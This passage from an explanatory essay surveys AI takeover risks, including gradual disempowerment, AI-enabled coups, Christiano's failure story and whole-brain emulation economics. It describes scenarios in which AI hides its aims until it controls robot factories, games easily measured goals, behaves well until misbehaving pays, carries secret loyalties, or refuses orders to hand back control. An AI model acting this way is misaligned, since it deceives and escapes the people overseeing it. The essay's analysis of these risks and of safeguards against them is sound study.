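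Seeing the records would not be enough to determine how dangerous a model is. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Auditors could therefore confirm that a company had followed its safety plan without knowing whether the plan was good enough.

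A speed limit avoids part of this problem, because it gives people more time even if they can't measure an AI's goals. Ten years of progress would take five years at twice the normal pace, and six months at twenty times. But enforcing a limit requires measuring progress fairly precisely. Anthropic's recent speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so an inspector could not have been sure whether the company was obeying a limit of twice that pace. Ord suggests, among other options, compulsory pauses whenever AI reaches certain levels of ability. These would also require measuring ability, but they would guarantee time for testing before the next step.

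Companies can choose to slow down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety. Stopping for a year while a rival carried on would be harder.

Conitzer examines this problem with a game in which two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer who starts gains 1, and each start does expected harm *r* to both developers. Two starts do twice as much harm as one in some versions, but no more than one in another, where self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does.

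| Harm *r* | If both start | Result for a developer if its rival starts | Result for a developer if its rival holds back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Harm doubles | Start: 0.5; hold back: −0.25 | Start: 0.75; hold back: 0 | Start, and both gain |
| 0.75 | Harm doubles | Start: −0.5; hold back: −0.75 | Start: 0.25; hold back: 0 | Start, although both lose |
| 1.5 | Harm doubles | Start: −2; hold back: −1.5 | Start: −0.5; hold back: 0 | Hold back |
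| 1.5 | Harm stays the same | Start: −0.5; hold back: −1.5 | Start: −0.5; hold back: 0 | Do what the rival does |

With a harm of 0.75, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to hold back needs penalties because each gains by breaking it. In the last row, neither gains by starting as long as it trusts the other to hold back. Inspections could be enough to keep both from starting in that case, and Chan and his co-authors want governments to develop inspection tools before an agreement becomes urgent. The developers also have to agree on how large the harm would be. If one thinks it is 0.25 and the other thinks it is 1.5, the first will want to start whatever the inspectors find.

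## Could domination come without an explosion, or from people who control AI?

Even if every AI company agreed not to start an intelligence explosion, AI could still come to dominate people. One system might become good enough at hacking or persuasion to seize power without improving itself. Companies and governments might hand over so much of their work to AI that people could no longer take it back. And if an explosion put one company's AI far ahead, the threat might come from the people who give it orders.

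### Gaining power before improving itself

Alex Mennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, argues that AI could take over before an explosion, the reverse of the order in most accounts. An explosion starts when AI becomes sufficiently better than people at AI research, but a decisive strategic advantage requires it to be sufficiently better at gaining power. An AI might be a mediocre researcher but notice a weakness in the world's banks or armies that no person would think of.

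In 2017, AI could not do AI research well, so Mennen thought this might be an especially hard skill for it. The evidence since then mostly supports the usual view that AI will become good at AI research before it is able to take over. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, but it has not shown that it could control a country. The skills needed for research and takeover also overlap, because an AI that can write and test complex programs can use the same ability to break into computers.

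AI could also gain power suddenly without self-improvement. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes a "hardware overhang", in which chips improve faster than software. Suppose the world's computers could run ten million copies of an AI as capable as a person, but nobody knew how to write the program. Once a human researcher worked it out, all ten million could start work, although no AI had improved another. A jump this large is less likely today, because companies already run very capable AI on their chips.

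AI could do great damage with much less power than it would need to rule. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to cause a global catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. Skill in a single field, such as biological or cyber warfare, might be enough. Such a catastrophe would not give an AI control of humanity's future, but governments struggling with the aftermath might be unable to stop the next AI that tried to take control.

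An AI with rivals might attack even if it expected to fail. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over now. In a year its chance would be 40% if no other AI had acted first, but there is an 80% chance that one will and ruin its plans. Waiting therefore gives it only an 8% chance, so it does better by attacking now.

Mennen expects an AI that has not gone through an explosion to be easier to stop. It would have a smaller advantage over people, so it would be more likely to fail at a takeover, and attempts to contain it would be more useful. People would also have more time to notice the danger. A takeover does not require an explosion, but these are good reasons to think an explosion makes a takeover more likely.

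An AI may be able to take control without attacking or escaping. Sotala describes one that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and no manager wants to risk their job by ignoring it, so the AI is running the company even though the managers still sign every decision.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to a whole society. People could permanently lose control through ordinary improvements in AI, even if no AI ever plotted against them. The argument has six steps:

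1. Governments, markets and culture serve people fairly well today, but they don't do so automatically.
2. People influence them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed, because a state or company that treats people too badly loses their work.
3. If AI does the work instead, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Some institutions already profit from harming people, for example by selling addictive products, and AI would help them do it more effectively.
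5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits on AI.
6. Eventually, people can't command resources or affect important decisions, and in the worst case they can't even keep themselves alive.

People have leverage over a government that needs their taxes. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If a quarter of the population goes on strike, the government could lose 20% of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. Now suppose that thirty years later, AI companies pay 95% of the taxes. The same strike would reduce revenue by at most 1.25%, and the government could ignore it. The government would also have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because its revenue would depend much less on the work of educated, healthy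 people.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries funded mainly by oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Those governments still need soldiers and police, but an automated army would end that dependence too.

The same change could affect what companies produce. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers' pay, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, companies would produce for whoever still had money, which might mostly be other companies run by AI.

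Competition makes this hard to stop. A trucking firm whose managers check every route may lose customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds. A country that insists on human officers making the decisions may fear an enemy whose AI reacts faster. Expecting automation can also speed it up, since a law firm that expects AI to replace its lawyers has little reason to train new ones.

People might be comfortable for much of this time. Suppose their incomes triple while the economy grows thirtyfold. They can buy more than before, but their share of total income falls by nine-tenths, and they lose much of their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and electricity tenfold, people could afford only 30% as much of them as at the start. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even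 their basic needs in a very rich economy.

If AI systems end up making the important decisions and people can't reverse that, AI has taken over, even without an explosion. It may not look like a takeover, because nobody has to use force. Still, a company that must automate or go bankrupt has little choice, and people can agree to each step without agreeing to lose control altogether.

### Whether people would let it happen

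People could try to keep their influence by owning the AI. A nurse with shares in an AI company would still have an income if hospitals stopped hiring nurses, and a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a pension. Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution would make people more dependent on the state just when the state stopped depending on them. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but that would not be possible for a person whose work nobody needs.

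People can also formally own something they no longer control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. However, British kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed, and James II fled the country. The people who own AI companies would probably notice too, and might fight to stay in control.

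Another hope is that everyone could have a loyal AI adviser to warn them and negotiate for them. In a discussion titled *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replies that this might not be enough. If several countries in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree to end the race, but they might also find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The co-author is unsure whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

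In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that forecasts in which people gradually lose influence to AI portray them as too passive. These forecasts include many ways in which the loss could feed on itself, but leave out the resistance and conflict that could slow or reverse it. People react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and even a sound bank may then fail. Similarly, workers who expected AI to make them powerless might force governments to restrict it while their strikes could still do damage. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect an AI breakthrough.

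This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but resistance can fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and worry that countries that restrict AI would fall behind those that don't. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

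Their argument shows that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Their case that the loss would be permanent is less convincing. As long as the systems obeyed, a determined government could order them to hand the work back, although this would become more expensive the longer people waited.

### When automated systems stop obeying

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar decline that can end with AI systems no longer following orders. It begins because AI is better at pursuing goals that people can easily measure. Suppose a police chief tells an AI to reduce the number of reported burglaries. The AI could do this by preventing burglaries or by discouraging victims from reporting them. At first, people would notice such tricks and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need other AI systems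 to check them, and those would also be pursuing something easy to measure.

Christiano then adds systems that seek influence for themselves. Like Bostrom's pi calculator, they might behave well until misbehaving served them better. If people corrected every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into changing course. Eventually, people would depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if many failed at once. A war or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures, or the army might ignore an order from military leaders.

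In this account, the worst outcomes require misaligned AI, while gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that follows instructions. The two could also combine. Companies and governments might hand control to AI systems because of competition, and discover only when they tried to take it back that some of the systems would not give it up.

Christiano thinks a fast takeoff would worsen these problems but not cause them. If the takeoff were fast enough, they would arise inside an AI company before the rest of society depended on AI.

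### People who use AI to seize power

Suppose an explosion gives one company or country a decisive strategic advantage, and its AI does exactly what it is told. The people who give the AI its orders could then take over, even though the AI itself has not.

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that seizing a country has always required many people's help. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. AI that could replace soldiers, officials and engineers would let a small group manage without them. The report describes three ways in which this could happen, and safeguards against each:

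| What the group has | Example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is openly loyal to a leader | A president gives the army robots that obey him even when he breaks the law | Military AI has to refuse illegal orders, and no single person can change its instructions |
| AI with a secret loyalty | The head of a company trains a model to serve her in secret, and the government uses it to run its ministries | Independent experts inspect models and the way the company trained them |
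| Powerful AI that nobody else can use | A few executives use their unreleased model to plan a coup and design weapons | Several institutions have access to equally capable AI, and the company records how its staff use it |

An intelligence explosion could make all three easier. The best unreleased model might be years ahead of anything available to the public. If AI did most of the research, a company would have fewer human employees who might notice a plot and report it. A secret loyalty in one model could also pass to its successors, like any other hidden flaw.

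Governments would have little time to react. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a scenario in which the events of the last century happened ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want to spread data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across several democratic countries before an explosion starts. They also think agreements to share power have to come early. People have a reason to sign one while they might still lose the race, but may not once they have won it. But if powerful AI is spread more widely, more people could misuse it, for example to make biological weapons.

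### How obedience can increase the danger

Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that it will seize power for itself, but it also makes AI more useful to anyone who wants to seize power with it. A general who suspects his robot army might turn on him has a good reason not to use it in a coup, and engineers remove that reason if they make the robots perfectly reliable.

*Misalignment or misuse?*, a paper that Leonard Dung co-wrote, argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse in this way. It recommends making AI more robust, using technical methods to control it and, above all, governing it well.

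Better alignment could be well worth having and still leave most of the danger in place. As an invented example, suppose it cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 2% but raises the risk of a coup by people using AI from 3% to 8%. The total risk then falls only from 13% to 10%.

Developers could train AI to refuse orders that break the law or the constitution. That would help against a general planning a coup, provided he couldn't retrain the AI or change the law. But the AI would have to judge which orders to refuse, and if it judged badly, it might also refuse legitimate attempts to correct it. It would probably be safest if the AI refused to help anyone seize power but never resisted when the proper authorities switched it off.

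A coup by people could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. A misaligned AI could help them win and then keep the power. If it handed the power over, that would be evidence that it was aligned with the plotters, but everyone else would still be under their control.

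### Four possible outcomes

An intelligence explosion is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI takeover, because each combination of the two in the table has a coherent scenario. A coup by people with obedient AI does not count here as an AI takeover.

| | AI takeover | No AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **Explosion** | One company's AI makes five years of progress in six months. It hides its aims until it controls robot factories and an automated army, then ignores every order to give them back. | AI brings a century of technological progress in a decade. Several countries share control of the data centres, the AI systems accept correction, and voters can still replace the people in charge. |
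| **No explosion** | AI improves steadily for forty years while competition pushes companies and governments to hand over one task after another. When people try to take back control, the AI systems refuse, and people can no longer manage without them. | AI improves steadily for forty years. Workers see their influence shrinking and, while their strikes still matter, win laws that keep people in charge of armies, courts and public spending. |

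## How close is whole-brain emulation, and does an intelligence explosion depend on it?

Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain, not even that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. A convincing emulation of a human brain is probably decades away unless AI speeds up the work a great deal. But an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on emulation, because developers used machine learning to build the AI systems that now help with AI research, without needing to copy a brain. Emulation is more likely to result from superintelligence than to lead to it.

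### What an emulation has to reproduce

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) proposes emulating a brain by scanning it in detail and building software from the scan. In their terms, a simulation only has to give the same outward results as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal processes.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked it about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the holiday or report that it didn't.

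Engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thoughts, just as someone can copy out a book in a language they can't read. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers would need a complete list of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

Whole-brain emulation works only if engineers can ignore everything below some level of detail. A program that emulates an old games console copies the console's logic and ignores the electrons in its circuits. In turbulent water, by contrast, tiny swirls affect large ones, so nobody can predict the flow accurately without modelling the tiny swirls. If brains are like turbulent water in this respect, emulation may be impossible in practice. Scientists still don't know which biological details an emulation would need to include.

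### Why a wiring map is not enough

Emulation requires three tasks:

- **Mapping the brain's structure.** Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
- **Recording its activity.** Researchers measure living neurons with electrodes, or give them a protein that glows when they are active and film them through a microscope.
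- **Building a working model.** Each neuron becomes an equation with adjustable settings, such as how quickly it recovers after firing. Researchers choose settings that reproduce the recordings, then connect the model to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

A connectome leaves out much of what a model of the brain needs. Electron microscopes show the shape of a connection but very little of its chemistry, which affects how strongly one neuron influences another. Hormones and other chemical signals also change how a circuit responds, so a hungry fly and a well-fed one may react differently to the same drop of sugar even if their wiring is identical. A connectome made at one moment also doesn't show how the connections change when the animal learns.

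The worm shows how large this gap is. Scientists published its wiring in 1986 but still can't emulate it. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), the 2025 report's project lead attributes this to a lack of neural recordings. A crawling worm swings its head and twists its body too quickly for current methods to follow every neuron. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons when researchers hold it still, and less than a third when it moves freely. This explanation is a good answer to critics who think the worm proves emulation can't work, but it also confirms that wiring alone is not enough.

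Recording larger brains is much harder. The best optical methods measure about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second each, or 20 million measurements a second in total. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many, and a human brain 17.2 trillion, 860,000 times as many. Light doesn't reach far into brain tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

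Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning to predict activity from structure. Researchers would record nearly every neuron in a small animal, map the same animal's brain, and work out how the recordings relate to the map. They could then apply what they learned to a mouse or human brain that they can map but can't fully record. One team has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and then scanned the same larva's brain. Nobody knows whether rules learned from fish would work for people.

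### What the 2008 roadmap expected

Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know how much detail an emulation would need, so they calculated the computing power required for several levels of detail. They used past trends to estimate when a million dollars would buy enough computing power. The earlier dates are based on how quickly prices had fallen for supercomputers, and the later ones on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

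| What the model includes | Operations per second for a human brain | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Also the electrical properties of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| Every single molecule | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

Most of the experts at a 2007 workshop expected emulation to need one of the first three levels. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the second level is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. They thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and money for large scanning facilities.

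Computing power has turned out to be less of an obstacle than feared. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation took about ten hours to cover five minutes of brain activity. But the researchers mostly guessed at the wiring, using a medical scan far too coarse to show single neurons, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of connections.

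*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, concludes that the main barrier is now experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom were partly right about money, since extra funding would pay for more microscopes and data. But nobody yet knows how to record every neuron in a mammal's brain at any price.

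### Costs and dates

Emulation becomes much harder as brains get larger. The table shows the current state of the data and Schons's estimates, which he calls optimistic, for a first convincing emulation.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Cost of a first emulation | Possible date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | – | – |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | About $100 million | Within three to eight years |
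| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, only partly checked | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain, mostly unchecked | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

Mapping the connections between neurons has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

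Mapping a mouse connectome now looks possible. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that it could take 17 years and require $7–21 billion worth of human checking. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. Google's PATHFINDER program reduces the checking about eightyfold. Another method swells brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. Researchers have not yet used these methods on a whole mouse brain, so Schons's estimate is a projection.

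His later dates are much less certain. He thinks the costs could be ten times higher and that emulation could take ten years longer for the mouse and 20 to 50 years longer for humans. A delay of 50 years would put the first human emulation near the end of the century.

Even then, the emulation would probably not be a copy of any particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. Such an emulation might learn and reason like a typical person without having any real person's memories. That could make it useful for research, but it wouldn't be enough to upload someone.

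### The simulated fruit fly

In March 2026, videos of a simulated fly made emulation look much closer. The fly walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off itself, and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* covered the announcement by the American company Eon Systems. The company's researchers then explained the work in more modest terms. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

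1. Something happens to the simulated body. For example, a leg touches sugar, and the program activates the matching taste neurons.
2. The signals spread through a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, based on a real fly's connectome.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of them control steering, another sets the walking speed, and others start cleaning or feeding.
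4. Separate controllers move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the video doesn't show that the brain model can coordinate six legs. The researchers used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and chose by hand how much each one affects the body. They compare their method to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals. They describe the fly's vision as somewhat "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does.

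The evidence for the brain model itself is better. In 2024, researchers in Berkeley gave an earlier version simulated sugar, and its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This suggests that wiring can explain a good deal of a simple, inborn behaviour. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with feeding.

Eon's fly also lacks most of what learning requires. A real fly that gets an electric shock whenever it meets a certain smell soon avoids the smell. The connections in Eon's model don't change with experience, so it would respond in much the same way the hundredth time as the first. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed testing whether an emulation preserves memories by training an animal, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation behaves as the animal was trained to. No model of a fly has come close to passing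 this test. Eon Systems also warns that its results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

### Emulation as a proof of possibility and as a route

Emulation plays different parts in Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments. Chalmers uses it to support the claim that human-level AI is possible:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to natural laws.
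2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be a human-level AI.
4. So, unless something stops people from using this ability, there will be human-level AI before long.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, so even a 50-year delay would not harm the argument. Some critics reject the second line. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might build a different kind of machine that uses the same processes. Others, such as the philosopher John Searle, doubt that an emulation would really have a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. He takes more seriously the possibility that something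 non-physical affects the brain and can't be emulated, but sees little evidence for it.

The argument from emulation was more useful in 2010, when no AI could do much research. Today's AI systems are more direct evidence of what machines can do than an emulation that nobody has built. Chalmers also argued from evolution and named machine learning as another way to reach human-level AI, so his case never relied on emulation alone.

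He also doesn't think that emulation would lead to superhuman AI by itself, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. To get further, engineers would have to alter the emulation, run it faster, or have many emulated researchers look for a better method.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists the five possible routes to superintelligence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as AI, whole-brain emulation, improvements to biological brains, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. Emulation was attractive because it would need no deep new theory, though it would need very advanced technology. It would have been a valuable alternative if AI research had stalled for lack of ideas, but AI research has not stalled.

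An intelligence explosion driven by machine learning doesn't need whole-brain emulation, either to show that it is possible or to bring it about. If emulation turned out to be impossible, Chalmers would lose one of his arguments and Bostrom one of his five routes to superintelligence, but the returns to AI research would stay the same.

Emulation could still have started an intelligence explosion if it had come first. A company with an emulation of one excellent AI researcher could have run a thousand copies and set them to work on building better AI. Whether those copies would come to dominate biological people is a separate question.

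### Emulated researchers and purpose-built AI

If human emulations became available now, they would probably be too expensive to compete with AI at research. Schons estimates that a human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics chips, even with the simplest kind of simulated neuron. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent and the model ran at natural speed, an hour of the emulation's work would cost $40,000. A human expert might charge $200 an hour, and the same chips could run hundreds of copies of a leading AI model. Engineers could probably make emulations much cheaper, but they, or AI systems, could make AI cheaper too.

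Emulations might not be very fast either. A detailed brain model has to update its neurons about every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and the chips have to exchange signals after each update. To run a hundred times faster than a brain, an emulation would have to finish each update in a millionth of a second, which is about as long as a single message takes to travel between machines in a data centre. On today's hardware, emulations would think at roughly human speed at best, though specialised hardware might help.

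Some people hope that emulations would make the arrival of superintelligence safer, because a copied human mind would start with human values. Schons first became interested in emulation partly for this reason, but AI has developed so quickly that he is now less certain. If superintelligence arrives in the next ten years and human emulation in the late 2040s, emulated researchers can't help make the first superintelligence safe. They might be able to if governments stopped development of more capable AI for long enough.

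An emulation might also be less trustworthy than the person it came from. A few drinks change the brain's chemistry only slightly but can greatly change a person's judgement. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry could be permanently impaired in a similar way. Some errors might appear only after months, for instance if the emulation formed new memories badly. Even a perfect copy of an honest person might behave differently after learning that it was software that others could copy, pause or delete.

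These doubts don't show that purpose-built AI would be safer. People have much more experience judging human character than judging an AI's goals, but developers can test an AI far more freely than they could test an emulated person, who might be able to suffer. Timing matters more, because even a trustworthy emulation can't make the arrival of superintelligence safer if the emulation comes afterward.

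### How each could speed up the other

Brain research could contribute to an intelligence explosion without producing an emulation. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom thought that work on emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning AI that borrows some of the brain's methods. This could happen before researchers built even a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind.

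In the discussion of Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2014) argued that emulation could bring an unusually sudden jump in technology, because people would be copying a finished design from nature. She compared it to picking the lock on a box of advanced nanotechnology, where slightly better lockpicks might bring no benefit until the box opened, and then a huge one. Christiano replied that people would probably learn useful principles from the brain long before they could copy it, so AI would improve along the way. He thought a huge jump was still possible if scanning and computing became good enough for emulation while scientists still understood the brain poorly.

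Christiano's view fits current research better, because scientists have to learn a lot about how neurons work just to choose the settings for a model of a fly's brain. But there is little sign so far that this knowledge is speeding up AI. Emulation is a tiny field, and leading AI models work very differently from brains. Still, a child learns to speak after hearing far fewer words than a language model reads in training. If researchers found out how and could build the method into AI, training might become much more efficient.

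AI is already helping emulation, as PATHFINDER shows, and superintelligent AI could help much more. It could trace neurons without human checking, design better experiments and find faster ways to run the model. Schons doubts that this would speed up the whole project as much as the computer work, because the project consists of dozens of steps in sequence, and many of them involve handling tissue. An AI might design an experiment in a second and then wait months for neurons to mature in a dish. Scanning also destroys the brain, so researchers could not go back to record an important molecule they had missed. They would therefore want to succeed with mice before scanning a person.

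Human emulation could therefore take a year or more after superintelligence arrived, but it might come decades earlier than Schons expects. If AI had taken over by then, people might have no say in how emulation was used.

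## Would copied human minds come to dominate biological humans?

If people could cheaply copy human minds and run them faster than brains, the copies would probably soon do nearly all the work and make most of the important decisions. Biological people might grow rich as investors or lose everything, depending on whether the copies continued to respect their property.

Emulations are a useful test of the takeover argument because each one starts with the motives of the person it was copied from. If emulations could still take control, fast, copyable minds would be a concern even when nobody had accidentally given them a strange goal.

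### Why wages would fall

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) uses standard economics to work out what would happen if emulations were the first machines to match human workers. Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human level by then. AI has advanced much too fast for this scenario to remain likely, but much of his economic analysis applies to any workers that companies can copy. Anders Sandberg, in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, calls such workers "economic plutonium", whether they are emulations or AI.

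In a hypothetical case, a company scans an excellent engineer, spends $1 million training the emulation for a job, and makes a thousand copies. Each copy runs at ten times human speed, so it lives through ten years in one calendar year. If each copy works 2,000 hours in each of those ten years, the thousand copies do 20 million hours of work, which would take 10,000 human engineers a year.

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed. If an emulation costs $1 an hour at human speed, it costs $10 an hour at ten times that speed, but does ten times as much. The year's work would then cost:

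| Who does the work | Total cost | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human engineers at $100 an hour | $2 billion | $100 |
| 1,000 copies that also sleep and take time off | $89 million | $4.43 |
| Short-lived copies that exist only while they work | $21 million | $1.05 |

Hanson thinks short-lived copies would do most of the work. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of an emulated surgeon who sleeps well for one night. The hospital saves that rested state, starts a copy of it each morning, and deletes the copy when it gets tired instead of letting it sleep.

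The company might charge nearly $100 an hour at first, but competitors would make their own copies as long as a copy earned more than it cost. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the wage would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get a second good emulation to compete for the job. Once about a thousand people have been scanned, he expects almost all wages to be at most about four times the hardware cost. In the example, that is $4 an hour, too little for a biological engineer who needs $10 an hour for food and rent.

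Governments could set a minimum wage or limit copying, but Hanson expects the business to move to the few places that allowed it, which would then outgrow the rest. None of this would happen at today's prices, since an emulation might cost $40,000 an hour to run.

### Why the economy would speed up

In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argues that a shortage of workers holds back growth today. In a standard model where machines account for 30% of output, doubling the machines alone raises output by 23%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. If workers were emulations, factories could produce them as fast as machines by making the computers that run them.

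He also points to the speed-ups in earlier history:

| Economy | Time to double | What limited growth |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | Sources of food |
| Farming | About 1,000 years | Good land |
| Industry | About 15 years | Skilled workers |
| Emulations (forecast) | A month or less | Eventually, space and raw materials |

Three past economies are weak evidence for a fourth, so the argument about workers matters more. Faster thinking adds little to that argument, because running one copy at ten times human speed costs as much as running ten copies at normal speed.

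Hanson may still underestimate how much economic growth depends on things other than workers. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. If the workforce grew much faster than the railways, ports and power lines, wages would fall as Hanson expects, but the economy would grow more slowly than he expects.

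### Rich retirees or owners of slaves

Biological people could no longer live on wages. Hanson expects them to be rich as a group, because their shares and land would gain value as the economy grew, but anyone without such assets would depend on charity. Emulations would crowd into a few dense cities and leave most of the Earth to biological people, whose share of the world's wealth would keep falling. Even if nobody wanted to harm them, biological people would lose their central place because emulations would do the work better and more cheaply.

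Hanson compares biological humans to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill even though they no longer need retirees' labour. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* finds this too optimistic, and expects that emulations so much cleverer than humans would find a way to take all the income. Retirees can also vote, have working children, and benefit from the fact that younger people expect to retire too. Emulations would never become biological, but they would also retire, by moving to slow, cheap hardware and living on their savings, so they would have their own reasons to want secure property.

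That protection would have to last a long time from the emulations' point of view. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson expects emulations to typically run a thousand times as fast as people, and their era to last perhaps a year or two. Two calendar years would then contain 2,000 years of emulated history. If biological people had a 5% chance of a government seizing their property in each of those twenty centuries, they would have a 64% chance of losing it within the two years. Hanson doesn't claim to know what would come after that era.

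The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) expects biological people to dominate the emulations instead. He thinks most people would feel little sympathy for software, so the law wouldn't protect it. Owners would copy docile people, test how much work each copy could do, and threaten the copies with terrible pain if they did less. He regards this as a great outcome for humanity because he doesn't believe emulations would be conscious.

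Hanson replies that enslaving emulations is hardly worth the trouble when a free emulation's wage barely covers the cost of running it. One of Caplan's readers raised a bigger problem for owners, who could hardly keep watch over their emulations. If the emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, an owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for what they experience as 2.7 years at a time. The owner could appoint emulated overseers, but would then have to trust them.

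### Groups of copies that act as one

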